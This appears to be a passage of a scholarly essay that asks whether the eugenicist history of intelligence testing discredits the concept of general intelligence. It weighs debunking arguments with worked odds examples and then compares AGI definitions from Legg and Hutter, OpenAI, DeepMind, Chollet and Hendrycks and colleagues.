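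In *Artificing intelligence*, Colin Koopman (2025), a philosopher at the University of Oregon, connects AI to the history of intelligence testing, a link that need not appear in a bibliography. People commonly see a tension between the fact that AI passes validated behavioural tests of intelligence and the fact that it produces discriminatory results. Koopman argues that the history of testing removes this tension. In his account, Terman and others designed tests that separated intelligence from moral traits and spread them through schools in the 1920s. The tests' wide use in later decades created the conditions in which Turing's work on machine intelligence was viable, which Koopman concludes led to "today's amoral AI". Without denying that AI is intelligent, he rejects the assumption that intelligence on its own will help with ethical and political problems.

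Terman only partly supports the first step. He wrote in 1916 that moral judgement "is a function of intelligence" and that all feeble-minded people are at least potential criminals. He expected low scores to go with crime, so he had not separated intelligence from morality in his theory. His practice supports Koopman better. He divided morality into the ability to foresee consequences and the capacity for self-restraint, and explained intelligent criminals as people who have the first without the second. To learn about the moral traits of 31 very bright children, he relied mostly on reports from their teachers and did not use his test.

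Spearman separated cognition from emotion and desire more sharply in *The Abilities of Man*. Using the scene in *Oliver Twist* where Fagin beats Oliver with a club, he distinguished what Fagin perceives, remembers and foresees, which he called cognition, from Fagin's anger and wish to cause pain. He compared a person's total cognitive ability to an instrument available for any of their strivings. This is close to the separation Koopman describes, though Spearman presented it as an ordinary scientific division of the subject. The testers may also have inherited it. According to Sabers en acció's *Psychology, human difference, and the controversial history of intelligence science*, the term "intelligence" was already losing its link to virtue and character by the nineteenth century.

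Koopman infers the link between the schools and Turing. Letters in which Turing discussed mental tests would strengthen the inference, as would reviews from the 1950s that compared his game to such a test. Turing's paper supports it only in part. He wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, so that a machine would not lose for lack of a human body, but he did not set morality aside. He listed being kind and telling right from wrong among the things people said a machine could never do, and he treated these as objections that needed an answer. Mass testing may still have made a behavioural test of intelligence seem natural to his readers. Such a claim about background conditions is hard to confirm, but the lack of a citation doesn't refute it.

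Other histories place AI's origins elsewhere. *Turing's Paradox and the Failure of the Sciences of Man* (2024) places them in the history of "simplified" people, whom the human sciences had reduced to something a machine could match. *An introduction to the history of AI* rejects the usual birth dates of 1950 and 1956 and traces AI through management, colonial rule and the Cold War. It describes its approach as genealogy in Foucault's sense, "less a search for origins" than a tracing of many connected events. One of its contributors, Jonnie Penn, compares AI researchers' claims to the mind with colonisers' declarations that land was ownerless, and offers the comparison as a heuristic. *Sordid Genealogies*, which connects Galton and Spearman to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, likewise calls itself a "conjectural history" in its title.

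Such parallels can suggest where to look, but they do not show that anyone borrowed anything. Their number is also a problem for anyone who thinks a single origin determines the character of AI. If historians can trace the field to office management about as well as to mental testing, a critic has to explain why the origin in mental testing matters more.

### How AI and AGI got their names

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender says it was a marketing term from the start. By her account, the four needed a label that would cover their varied research topics, appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication. The proposal rests on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning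 or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

That sentence does not assume a single general ability or a scale on which to rank people. For psychology, the proposal draws on Kenneth Craik, who thought that the brain builds small models of the world to predict events. Nothing in it depends on Binet, Terman or Spearman. McCarthy and his co-authors lived in a country where intelligence tests were familiar, so the tests may have affected what they associated with the word "intelligence". But the documents show only that the proposal and the tests share that word.

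Two people separately coined the term "artificial general intelligence". In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud used it for AI systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could replace people in industrial or military work. The phrase did not catch on. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build broadly capable AI, and asked friends for a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel adopted it and learned of Gubrud's earlier use some years later.

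Legg has explained that the word "general" distinguishes systems with broad abilities from those built for one task. Psychologists had been using "general intelligence" for a century by then, and Legg may well have known the phrase from them. But he did not need their theory to make the contrast, because a chess program that can do nothing else is narrow whether or not people's scores on different tests rise and fall together.

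Documented borrowing from psychology comes a few years later. Legg and Hutter included definitions by Binet and Terman in their 2007 collection, and drew on such definitions when they wrote their own. Later, Bubeck used the 1994 editorial, and Hendrycks and his co-authors borrowed from psychology in their definition of AGI. AI research has borrowed methods too. In the 1960s Thomas Evans, a student of Minsky's, wrote a program that solved geometric analogy problems like those in intelligence tests. More recently, *Defining Intelligence* proposed a discipline of "AI metrics" modelled on psychometrics.

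The strongest evidence that mental testing has influenced AI therefore comes from work done long after the field was named. Researchers renewed the connection in this century and cited their sources, so defenders cannot dismiss it as ancient history, but critics still cannot say that AI grew out of mental testing and has carried its assumptions from the beginning. These researchers took a definition or a list of abilities from mental testing, not the policies that Terman or Spearman had advocated. The table grades each link by the documentary evidence for it.

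| Link | What passed | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galton to Spearman, 1904 | A research question, test weights and, through Pearson, statistics | Spearman's acknowledgements | Documented borrowing |
| Spearman to Binet, 1905 | Nothing known | Binet's hostile review | Shared background |
| Binet to Terman, 1916 | The test method | The test's name and Terman's dedication | Documented borrowing |
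| Galton to Terman, 1916 | Belief in inherited ability and eugenic aims | Terman's statements and his article on Galton | Shared background |
| Army tests to Brigham, 1923 | Data | Brigham's book | Documented borrowing |
| Spearman to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | A method for finding broad abilities in test scores | Cattell's training and publications | Documented borrowing |
| Spearman to the 1994 editorial | The idea of a very general mental ability | Cattell's signature | Shared background |
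| Mental testers to Turing, 1950 | Intelligence as separate from character | Koopman's inference | Shared background |
| Mental testers to the Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | "Intelligence" | No citation or distinctive idea in common | Shared word |
| Mental testers to the name "AGI", 1997 and 2002 | "General intelligence" | Gubrud's paper and Goertzel's and Legg's recollections | Shared word |
| Psychologists to Legg and Hutter, 2007, and Bubeck's team, 2023 | Definitions | Quotations and citations | Documented borrowing |
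| The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025 | A list of abilities | Their own description of their method | Documented borrowing |

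## Judging whether the origin is evidence against the concept

A historian could document every link between Galton and modern testing without learning whether general intelligence exists. The history bears on that question only if it weakens people's reasons for thinking that general intelligence is real.

### The Napoleon pill

Richard Joyce imagines a pill that disposes people to form beliefs about Napoleon. Suppose a woman learns that she has the concept of Napoleon only because someone slipped her such a pill years ago. According to Queloz, Joyce thinks this discovery undermines all her beliefs that imply Napoleon existed, such as the belief that he lost at Waterloo. It does not show that they are false, and Joyce advises suspending judgement until there is solid evidence either way.

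The argument concerns the claim that Napoleon existed. A pill could easily give people the concept of a general who never lived, so if someone got the concept of Napoleon from a pill, their having it is not evidence that he existed.

It therefore matters what people who use a concept think exists. Some people who talk about general intelligence mean only that pupils differ in how well they handle mental tasks, which any teacher can observe. Others mean that a single underlying ability explains those differences. That is a much larger claim, and most people who accept it do so because experts do. As Ballantyne (2015) notes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, we get most of our beliefs from what others tell us.

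The pill counts against the woman's concept because two conditions hold. First, the process that gave her the concept would have done so whether or not there was anything for the concept to pick out. Srinivasan calls this "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth. Second, she has no independent support, meaning evidence whose force does not depend on that process. Most people learned about Napoleon at school, and which school they went to was largely an accident. But their teachers relied on books that go back to people who met him, and if he had never lived, the teachers would probably have taught something else.

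The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. The clunking noise in the driver's car is one example. Another, from White's *You just believe that because* (2010), is the remembered name that leads someone to think a friend's baby is a boy. So a debunker has to show that the explanation of a belief includes nothing that would count as a reason for it. Korman's *Debunking arguments* describes philosophers attempting this on subjects including colour, free will, logic and religion. In each case they argue from what does or does not explain people's beliefs to a negative conclusion about those beliefs.

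Origins matter more directly when authority depends on history. An elected government's authority depends on its having won an election, and Queloz gives the example of Catholic clerics, who trace their authority to the Apostles. Similarly, anyone who accepts the concept of general intelligence because it emerged from neutral measurement, as the title of Spearman's 1904 paper suggests it did, is relying on its history, but someone who accepts it because of later data is not.

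### The argument in odds

The effect of a bad origin is easier to follow with numbers, which are invented here. Odds compare how likely a claim is to be true with how likely it is to be false, so odds of 4:1 in favour mean a probability of 80%. New evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1:1, or 50%, that a concept refers to something real. She learns that experts widely accept the concept, which she judges four times as likely if it refers to something real as if it doesn't. Her odds rise to 4:1, or 80%. She then learns that acceptance spread because a rich foundation funded only research that used the concept, and would have done so whether or not the concept referred to anything real. Given that funding, wide acceptance is equally likely in both cases, so the factor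 of 4 becomes 1 and her confidence returns to 50%.

Her confidence does not fall to zero, because a source that is no better than chance tells her nothing, and so it can't tell her that the concept is empty. The same result holds for any instrument that gives one of two readings and is equally reliable whichever is correct. If *p* is someone's confidence in a claim before the reading, and *r* is the chance that the instrument reads correctly, her confidence after a positive reading should be

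*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is one half, this equals *p*. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* applies the formula to someone who sees a wall that looks red and then hears that her colour vision is no better than chance in these conditions. If she was 80% confident that the wall was red before she looked, she should return to 80%, and if she was 40% confident, to 40%. Two people can therefore respond correctly to the same discreditable history of general intelligence and still disagree about whether general intelligence exists, because their prior confidence in it differed.

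Now suppose the reader finds independent evidence with a factor of 9. Her odds become 9:1 and her confidence 90%. If she had known of this evidence from the start and had also trusted the experts, her odds would have been 36:1, or about 97%. Learning about the foundation would then have lowered her confidence by only seven percentage points. So a shameful history can make very little difference to someone who has good independent evidence.

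But she should check where that evidence came from. Suppose the factor of 9 combines two sets of studies that contribute a factor of 3 each, and the foundation paid for one set and published only the favourable results. That set no longer counts, which leaves odds of 3:1 and a confidence of 75%.

| What the reader takes into account | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1:1 | 50% |
| Wide acceptance, at face value | 4:1 | 80% |
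| Wide acceptance that spread for reasons unrelated to truth | 1:1 | 50% |
| The same, with independent evidence worth 9:1 | 9:1 | 90% |
| The same, with only 3:1 of that evidence left | 3:1 | 75% |
| Acceptance through a process that favoured empty concepts by 4:1 | 1:4 | 20% |
| The same, with independent evidence worth 9:1 | 9:4 | 69% |

The outcome of a real process usually depends at least a little on the truth. James McKeen Cattell's sensory tests did not predict grades at Columbia, and American psychologists later adopted Binet's method. If the failure helped cause the change, acceptance depended partly on whether a test worked, and the factor for wide acceptance would be above 1. It might still be well below 4, because a test can predict grades without measuring a single general ability.

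### Processes that favour empty concepts

A concept's origin counts against it only if the process that spread it was more likely to do so if nothing fits the concept than if something does. Suppose the makers of Joyce's pill use only fictional generals. Someone who learns that her concept of Napoleon came from one of these pills then has a reason to think that he never lived. Jong and Visala make a similar distinction for religious belief in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*. Most evolutionary debunking arguments appeal to an "off-track" process, one that does not track the truth, but a modified argument could appeal to a process that tracks falsehood.

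In the table, this lowers the factor for wide acceptance from 1 to one quarter, and confidence falls to 20%. Independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9:1 would still raise it to 69%.

Critics of general intelligence would need unusual evidence to make this stronger argument. Showing that officials wanted to rank people isn't enough, because such officials may prefer a test that measures something. Critics might instead argue that institutions preferred a vague concept because no result could embarrass them. Historians could look for signs of this, such as officials who rejected a clearer definition after it gave unwelcome results. Without such evidence, a bad origin can at most cancel the support that wide acceptance seemed to give the concept.

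### What counts as the same method

Srinivasan thinks the best hope for turning examples like the pill into a general argument is a principle called safety. A belief is safe if the method behind it could not easily have led to a false belief. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan, 2015) gives the example of someone bad at arithmetic who guesses that 236 plus 582 is 818. The answer is correct, but guessing could easily have produced a wrong one, so the belief is unsafe and the guesser does not know the sum.

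To apply this principle, people have to agree on what the method was. Srinivasan imagines a critic who dismisses her feminist commitments as left-wing indoctrination. If her method was to believe what her political upbringing taught her, it was unsafe, because other upbringings teach the opposite. She would reply that she reflected on women's experiences using feminist theory, and that people with patriarchal beliefs use a different and worse method. The critic would answer that she can call her method better only by assuming the commitments in dispute. Philosophers call the question of how broadly to describe a method the generality problem. Under very broad descriptions hardly any belief comes out as reliable, and under very narrow ones every belief does.

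Spearman's work raises the same difficulty. A critic could describe his method as looking for the kind of ability Galton's circle expected to find, and a defender could describe it as calculating correlations between test results and school rankings. Someone who already thinks the correlations revealed a real ability will find the second description more natural.

The odds in the example depend on a similar choice. To say that acceptance would have spread either way, the reader has to imagine the same process applied to an empty concept and decide what counts as "the same process". Sometimes the evidence limits that choice. If the foundation's letters show that its directors never read the research, both sides can agree about how the money affected acceptance, even if they disagree about the concept. Srinivasan's objection is strongest when the two sides cannot describe what happened without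 first settling who was right.

### Whether the argument defeats itself

Srinivasan also objects that a debunking argument threatens its own premises. Someone who holds that beliefs with accidental origins are unjustified must rely on a theory of justification, and people's theories of justification have accidental origins too. She remarks that people are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they trained in philosophy at Oxford in recent years. By the debunker's own standard, that seems a reason to doubt the principle. She raises the same objection to four other versions of the argument, including one that rests on the claim that beliefs are unjustified if their truth plays no part in explaining them.

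This shows only that the debunker can give other people little reason to accept the conclusion, which could still be true. Srinivasan adds that pointing this out is not a satisfactory defence on its own, because the people under attack may accept the debunker's premises themselves, in which case their own view undermines itself.

Sharon Street, who argues that evolution shaped our moral judgements regardless of any independent moral truth, has replied that people widely agree about what counts as a reason for belief. Others say their arguments rely only on good scientific practice. Srinivasan answers them that scientific practice supports a general concern with reliability, but that nobody has tested the detailed principles in these arguments in a laboratory.

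The objection is less troubling for a limited claim about one concept. The reader in the example needs only the rule that a fact supports neither side if it is equally likely whichever side is right. She doesn't need the broader claim that accidental origins always undermine beliefs. Someone could ask where people got that rule, but defenders of general intelligence also rely on it, for instance when they check whether a badly designed test could have produced an apparent result. An argument that treats all socially shaped concepts as suspect has no comparable premise that both sides accept.

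### Genealogical luck

People who keep a belief after learning that they could easily have held the opposite must assume they were lucky in their background. Srinivasan calls this good genealogical luck. Assuming such luck is sometimes harmless. William Paley, an English clergyman who died four years before Charles Darwin was born, took the apparent design in nature as evidence of a designer. People born after Darwin know better partly because of when they were born. They can say so without arrogance because they can describe evidence that would probably have changed Paley's mind.

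Srinivasan finds moral and religious disagreements harder. A Christian has little reason to think that more evidence would persuade a Hindu, who may be just as intelligent and sincere. Each can claim to be the lucky one, but only by assuming that their own religion is true. She does not conclude that such claims are always unjustified. In one of her examples, a friend whose judgement is normally as good as yours thinks that homosexuality is immoral. You may reasonably conclude that something has distorted his judgement, even though your only reason is that homosexuality is not immoral.

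She also thinks it matters who claims to be lucky. Governments have claimed superior insight to justify dominating others. It seems different to her when Black women say their position lets them see things about race and gender that others miss.

A defender of general intelligence could appeal to luck by arguing that eugenicists funded the search and wanted a particular answer, but happened to find something real. This is possible, since people have made real discoveries for bad reasons. But a defender who has independent evidence can present it without mentioning luck, as Darwin's successors can. Without such evidence, the appeal to luck gives someone who has already lost confidence in the concept no reason to trust it.

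### Philosophers who accept some debunking

The philosophers who are most sympathetic to debunking also limit it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, treats arguments from evolution as examples of a form of reasoning that people also use outside ethics, but thinks they face serious obstacles within ethics. One is that they assume there are objective moral truths, since otherwise our moral beliefs would have nothing to be wrong about. Another is that a philosopher who accepts that evolution discredits all moral views cannot also use it to discredit only a selected one. Similarly, if critics of general intelligence say that any concept shaped by power is suspect, they put their own moral and political concepts at risk too.

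Street accepts the sweeping argument but draws a different conclusion from it. As Srinivasan reports, Street argues that if moral truths did not depend on us, it would be a coincidence that evolution had led us to them. Street therefore keeps the moral judgements but gives up the idea that moral truths are independent of people's attitudes. Srinivasan notes that defenders of a concept can make a similar move. Defenders of general intelligence, for example, could say that it is whatever combination of abilities a society chooses to value. That would protect the concept from the charge of being empty, but they could no longer say that Spearman discovered it, or that it explains why the same people do well on different tests.

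In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Katia Vavova sums up the argument from evolution as "you just believe what you do because you evolved to" and rejects it, but she accepts that good evidence of error is a reason to revise a belief. She distinguishes having such evidence from lacking proof of one's own reliability. Nobody can prove that all of their faculties are reliable without using some of them, so demanding such proof invites doubt about everything. Asking for evidence of error is fairer, but that evidence is hard to obtain in ethics, because a debunker has to assume something about what the moral truth is to show that evolution led people away from it.

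Critics of early mental testing can show errors in it without taking a view on general intelligence. Brigham withdrew his racial rankings, and Terman accepted diagnoses of people who had died before the tests existed. Such errors are a reason to give less weight to these men's endorsement of the concept, but they don't show that the concept refers to nothing.

White is more sceptical. Srinivasan counts him and herself among the philosophers who see no plausible way to infer from an origin that is indifferent to truth that people lack knowledge. Their doubts matter most when people have assessed the evidence for themselves. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the example of a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia who has to work out whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She starts at 50%, reads her gauges and becomes confident that she does. Ground control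 then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that makes pilots no better than chance at this sort of reasoning while everything seems normal to them. Ground control is wrong and she has reasoned well, but she has every reason to trust the message.

Many philosophers, including Vavova, think the pilot should go back to about 50%, though others, including White and Srinivasan, disagree. The usual rule for updating probabilities would have her keep her conclusion, because before take-off she would have said that the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel a given set of readings indicates. The formula that works for the red wall is therefore hard to apply to doubts about one's own reasoning.

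A journalist who believes in general intelligence because experts do is like the person looking at the wall, and the odds apply directly. A psychologist who has analysed the test data herself, and then learns that her training goes back to Spearman, is closer to the pilot. Philosophers disagree about how far she should lower her confidence. But she can ask someone with different training to repeat the analysis, an option the pilot may lack.

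### Independent evidence

Learning that a source is worthless is no reason to doubt evidence from elsewhere. In an example of Srinivasan's, Mary tells the truth exactly half the time, and she says Liz is in Hawaii. Given only Mary's word, the chance that Liz is there is 50%. But someone who has just seen Liz in Oxford knows she isn't in Hawaii, and does not need to study Mary's record further.

New evidence is not always independent. If a psychologist validates a new intelligence test by showing that its scores agree with those of the Stanford-Binet, the result is only as good as the Stanford-Binet. The agreement may show that the two tests measure the same thing, but they could share the same fault. When a method is used to confirm its own reliability, philosophers call it bootstrapping. They disagree about whether it is ever acceptable, since people also have to use their senses to test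 their senses. In mental testing, researchers can usually avoid the problem by comparing scores with something that did not come from a test.

Evidence is more convincing when the people who produced it wanted a different answer. Friedrich Tiedemann's skull measurements are good support for the accuracy of Samuel Morton's because Tiedemann was arguing for racial equality. But motive is only a guide, because an opponent who reuses the original data can repeat the original mistake, and a supporter with a sound method and new data may avoid it. Whether any evidence on g meets this standard depends on what the tests measure, which cannot be determined from history alone.

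### The critics' own concepts

The same test applies to the concepts that critics use, some of which have awkward origins. Galton coined the word "eugenics" and shaped the concept it expresses. Bender relied on construct validity when she criticised Microsoft's tests of GPT-4, and that concept comes from mental testing itself. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in a 1955 article on psychological tests. If a bad origin were enough to discredit a concept, critics would have to give up both of these concepts.

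The concepts of eugenics and construct validity both have support that doesn't depend on their origins. Eugenicists described their aims in their own books and campaigned for laws to achieve them, so nobody needs to trust Galton's theories to know that the movement existed. Anyone can also follow the reasoning behind construct validity, whatever they think of intelligence tests. For example, a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning and still not measure height.

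Other claims by critics have less support of this kind. A defender of AGI research might say that critics see racial hierarchy in it only because their academic departments reward people for finding hidden domination. If those departments would reward the finding whether or not it was correct, the number of scholars who agree with it is weak evidence. The critics would need to show how the research affects people, just as defenders of general intelligence need more than agreement among psychologists.

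This symmetry shows that an accidental or disreputable origin is not enough by itself to discredit a concept, since critics do not apply that standard to their own ideas. Both sides must also discount agreement that has nothing to do with the truth. General intelligence may still be a flawed concept, even if the critics' concepts are flawed too. One side may also have far better independent evidence than the other. People whom schools and institutions have sorted by test scores may know things about the effects that the testers do not.

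### A checklist

1. **Was the process indifferent to truth?** Imagine that the concept is empty, and ask whether the same people would have adopted it anyway. Look for cases in which they dropped an idea because it failed. If the process was indifferent, disregard wide acceptance and return to your earlier confidence. Go lower only if the process favoured empty concepts.
2. **Is there independent evidence?** Set aside everything that gets its force from the same process, including new tests that researchers validated only against old ones. Then judge the concept on what remains.
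3. **Who produced that evidence?** Find out who paid for it, whose data and methods it uses, and whether an unwelcome result would have been published. Give more weight to findings from people who hoped for the opposite, provided that they collected their own data.

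## Looking for inherited assumptions in definitions of AGI

If the early testers' conception of intelligence survives in AI research, it should show up in the definitions that researchers use now. The history suggests five assumptions to look for:

1. Intelligence is one quantity, as Spearman concluded from his correlations.
2. Testers can rank minds by how much of it they have, as Brigham ranked groups of army recruits.
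3. It is fixed or innate, as Galton and Terman believed.
4. More of it makes someone better overall, and not just better at certain tasks. Galton wrote of the "comparative worth" of races.
5. It entitles those who have it to rule. Spearman and Hart imagined requiring a minimum test score for voting.

These assumptions don't have to go together. A decathlon produces a single total and a ranking, but nobody concludes that sprinting and throwing the discus are one ability. A single score therefore shows only that someone wanted a summary, not that they believed in a single underlying quantity. One can check a definition by asking whether a person could accept it and reject the assumption without contradiction.

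### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of chess or a guessing game with coins.
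- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
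- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. But the formula can still rank some agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it earns reward in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, but no real computer could run it.

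Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They argue for this partly from intelligence tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated rule also fits and gives 58. Testers mark 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that using the razor is considered intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to the razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, under this weighting, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

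The formula clearly contains the first two assumptions. It gives every agent one number, and Legg and Hutter count the resulting comparisons "on a single scale" as an advantage.

Whether the formula treats intelligence as innate is less obvious. V counts reward from the agent's first move, so the score already reflects whatever the agent will learn during the test. In that sense, the formula measures what an agent brings to the test before any experience there. But it doesn't imply that this is unchangeable. An engineer can rewrite the agent or train it beforehand, and the result counts as a different agent with its own score. The formula also doesn't specify whether a high score is good for anyone else, since the rewards could be for anything, and it doesn't give anyone authority.

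### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the weights do too. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two environments, chess and a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down". A simple learner earns 0.9 in the alternation game and 0 in chess, while a chess program earns 0 in the alternation game and 0.9 in chess. On machine A, the alternation game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 6. Machine B has chess built in, so chess takes 3 bits and the alternation game takes 6.

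| | Weight of alternation | Weight of chess | Simple learner's score | Chess program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.113 | 0.014 |
| Machine B | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.014 | 0.113 |

The ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed. Mathematicians often ignore the choice of machine because any such machine can run another's programs using a translation program that adds only a fixed number of bits. In this formula, though, the extra bits are in the exponent, so 3 of them change a weight by a factor of 8. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

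*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that without a restriction on the machine, the effect can be arbitrarily large. One proof constructs an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. It then gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With another construction, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score.

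Leike and Hutter call machines that produce such weights "unnatural", but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, but the resulting mathematical problem has no solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone then has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". A 2007 paper that Hutter also co-wrote had listed objectivity among the measure's virtues.

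This fault did not come from mental testing. The reference machine comes from a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and the formula would still depend on it if Legg and Hutter removed every reference to psychologists from their paper. The underlying difficulty is older, since anyone who combines results from many tasks into one score has to choose weights and justify them. Legg and Hutter noticed it in human tests, where the testers' culture and values affect which problems they include and how much each counts. They hoped to avoid it by basing the weights on computation. People who rank universities or hospitals have the same difficulty, and they did not inherit it from eugenics.

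### Paid work, percentiles and speed of learning

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition owes little to mental testing. It requires no single ability, since a system could qualify by being good at thousands of unrelated jobs, and it classifies systems only as AGI or not. But "most" requires a measure of work, such as hours or wages, and the result could change even if the system doesn't. If software makes translation almost free, for example, it is unclear whether translation still counts as economically valuable.

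Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the objection that the charter treats other work as less valuable. A parent's unpaid care of a child is an obvious example. So the charter comes closer than Legg and Hutter's formula to assuming that more is better, though its standard is what buyers will pay for. OpenAI also separates having AGI from benefiting from it, since the same sentence states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

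Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in 2023, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The levels are based on what systems can do, not how they do it, and exclude physical tasks. A system's level depends on percentiles of human performance, so testers have to rank people on a task before they can place a machine. A modern IQ score similarly gives a person's position relative to other people. Legg and Hutter rejected that approach for machines, since some could be many orders of magnitude better than others. The DeepMind levels thus contain the assumption about ranking, but only partly the one about a single quantity, because one level summarises results on many tasks.

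François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If one program needs a thousand practice games to become good at chess and another needs a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided that they started with the same knowledge. The definition is useful for distinguishing a system that can learn from one whose developers have already taught it the answers. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported how leading models scored in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in a series that Chollet began. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 all scored below 1%, while humans scored 100%. Developers have released stronger models since.

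Chollet drew inspiration from g, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that he takes for granted a range of tasks that fit "the human experience", although people's experiences differ. His definition separates what someone has learned from how well they can learn. This also brings it close to psychologists' older idea of "fluid" intelligence, which Legg and Hutter describe as a flexible innate ability. Terman mistakenly treated low scores as signs of an inborn, permanent defect. Chollet's definition doesn't require that assumption, since a developer can make a system learn faster.

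### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition and the one most closely connected to human testing. It counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, gives each a weight of 10%, and lists tasks for each. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

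| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
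| Total | 27% | 57% |

These are the latest scores on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues, so they say little about the models of late 2026.

The total depends heavily on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for 5% each, it would score 48.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weightings could be reasonable and that they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth.

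*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a different objection, that an ordinary average lets high scores make up for low ones. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Both models would then score zero, because neither could store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem, pointing out that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

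"A Definition of AGI" is less consistent about whether intelligence is one thing. It describes human cognition as "not a monolithic capability", but also compares overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, citing Arthur Jensen, a psychologist best known for arguing that genes partly explain racial gaps in IQ. The comparison suggests a single quantity, but it doesn't match the paper's scoring. According to the paper, an engine's weakest parts limit its power, whereas the paper's score is an average, so one weak part can lower it by at most a tenth of the possible total.

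Their definition gives credit for calculus, history and spelling, so it measures schooling as well as aptitude and does not treat intelligence as innate. They also do not assume that more ability is always good, since the same paper describes AIs that could engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid.

Brigham's two criticisms of the army tests, about the mixed total and about language, both apply to this definition, so they are a better guide to what it has inherited. The definition's total adds reaction time to knowledge of history, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. A well-educated adult who reads only Korean would fall short of 100% on many of them. This does little harm if nobody uses the tests to score people, but it means that "human level" in this definition refers to the level of only some humans.

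### The results

| Definition | One quantity | Ranks minds | Fixed or innate | More is better overall | Right to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Yes | Yes, any two agents | No, though it scores ability before experience | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Only as passing or failing | No | Partly, by market value | No |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partly, as a summary | Yes, by human percentile | No | No | No |
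| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes, over a chosen range of tasks | Yes | No, though it separates learning ability from learned skill | No | No |
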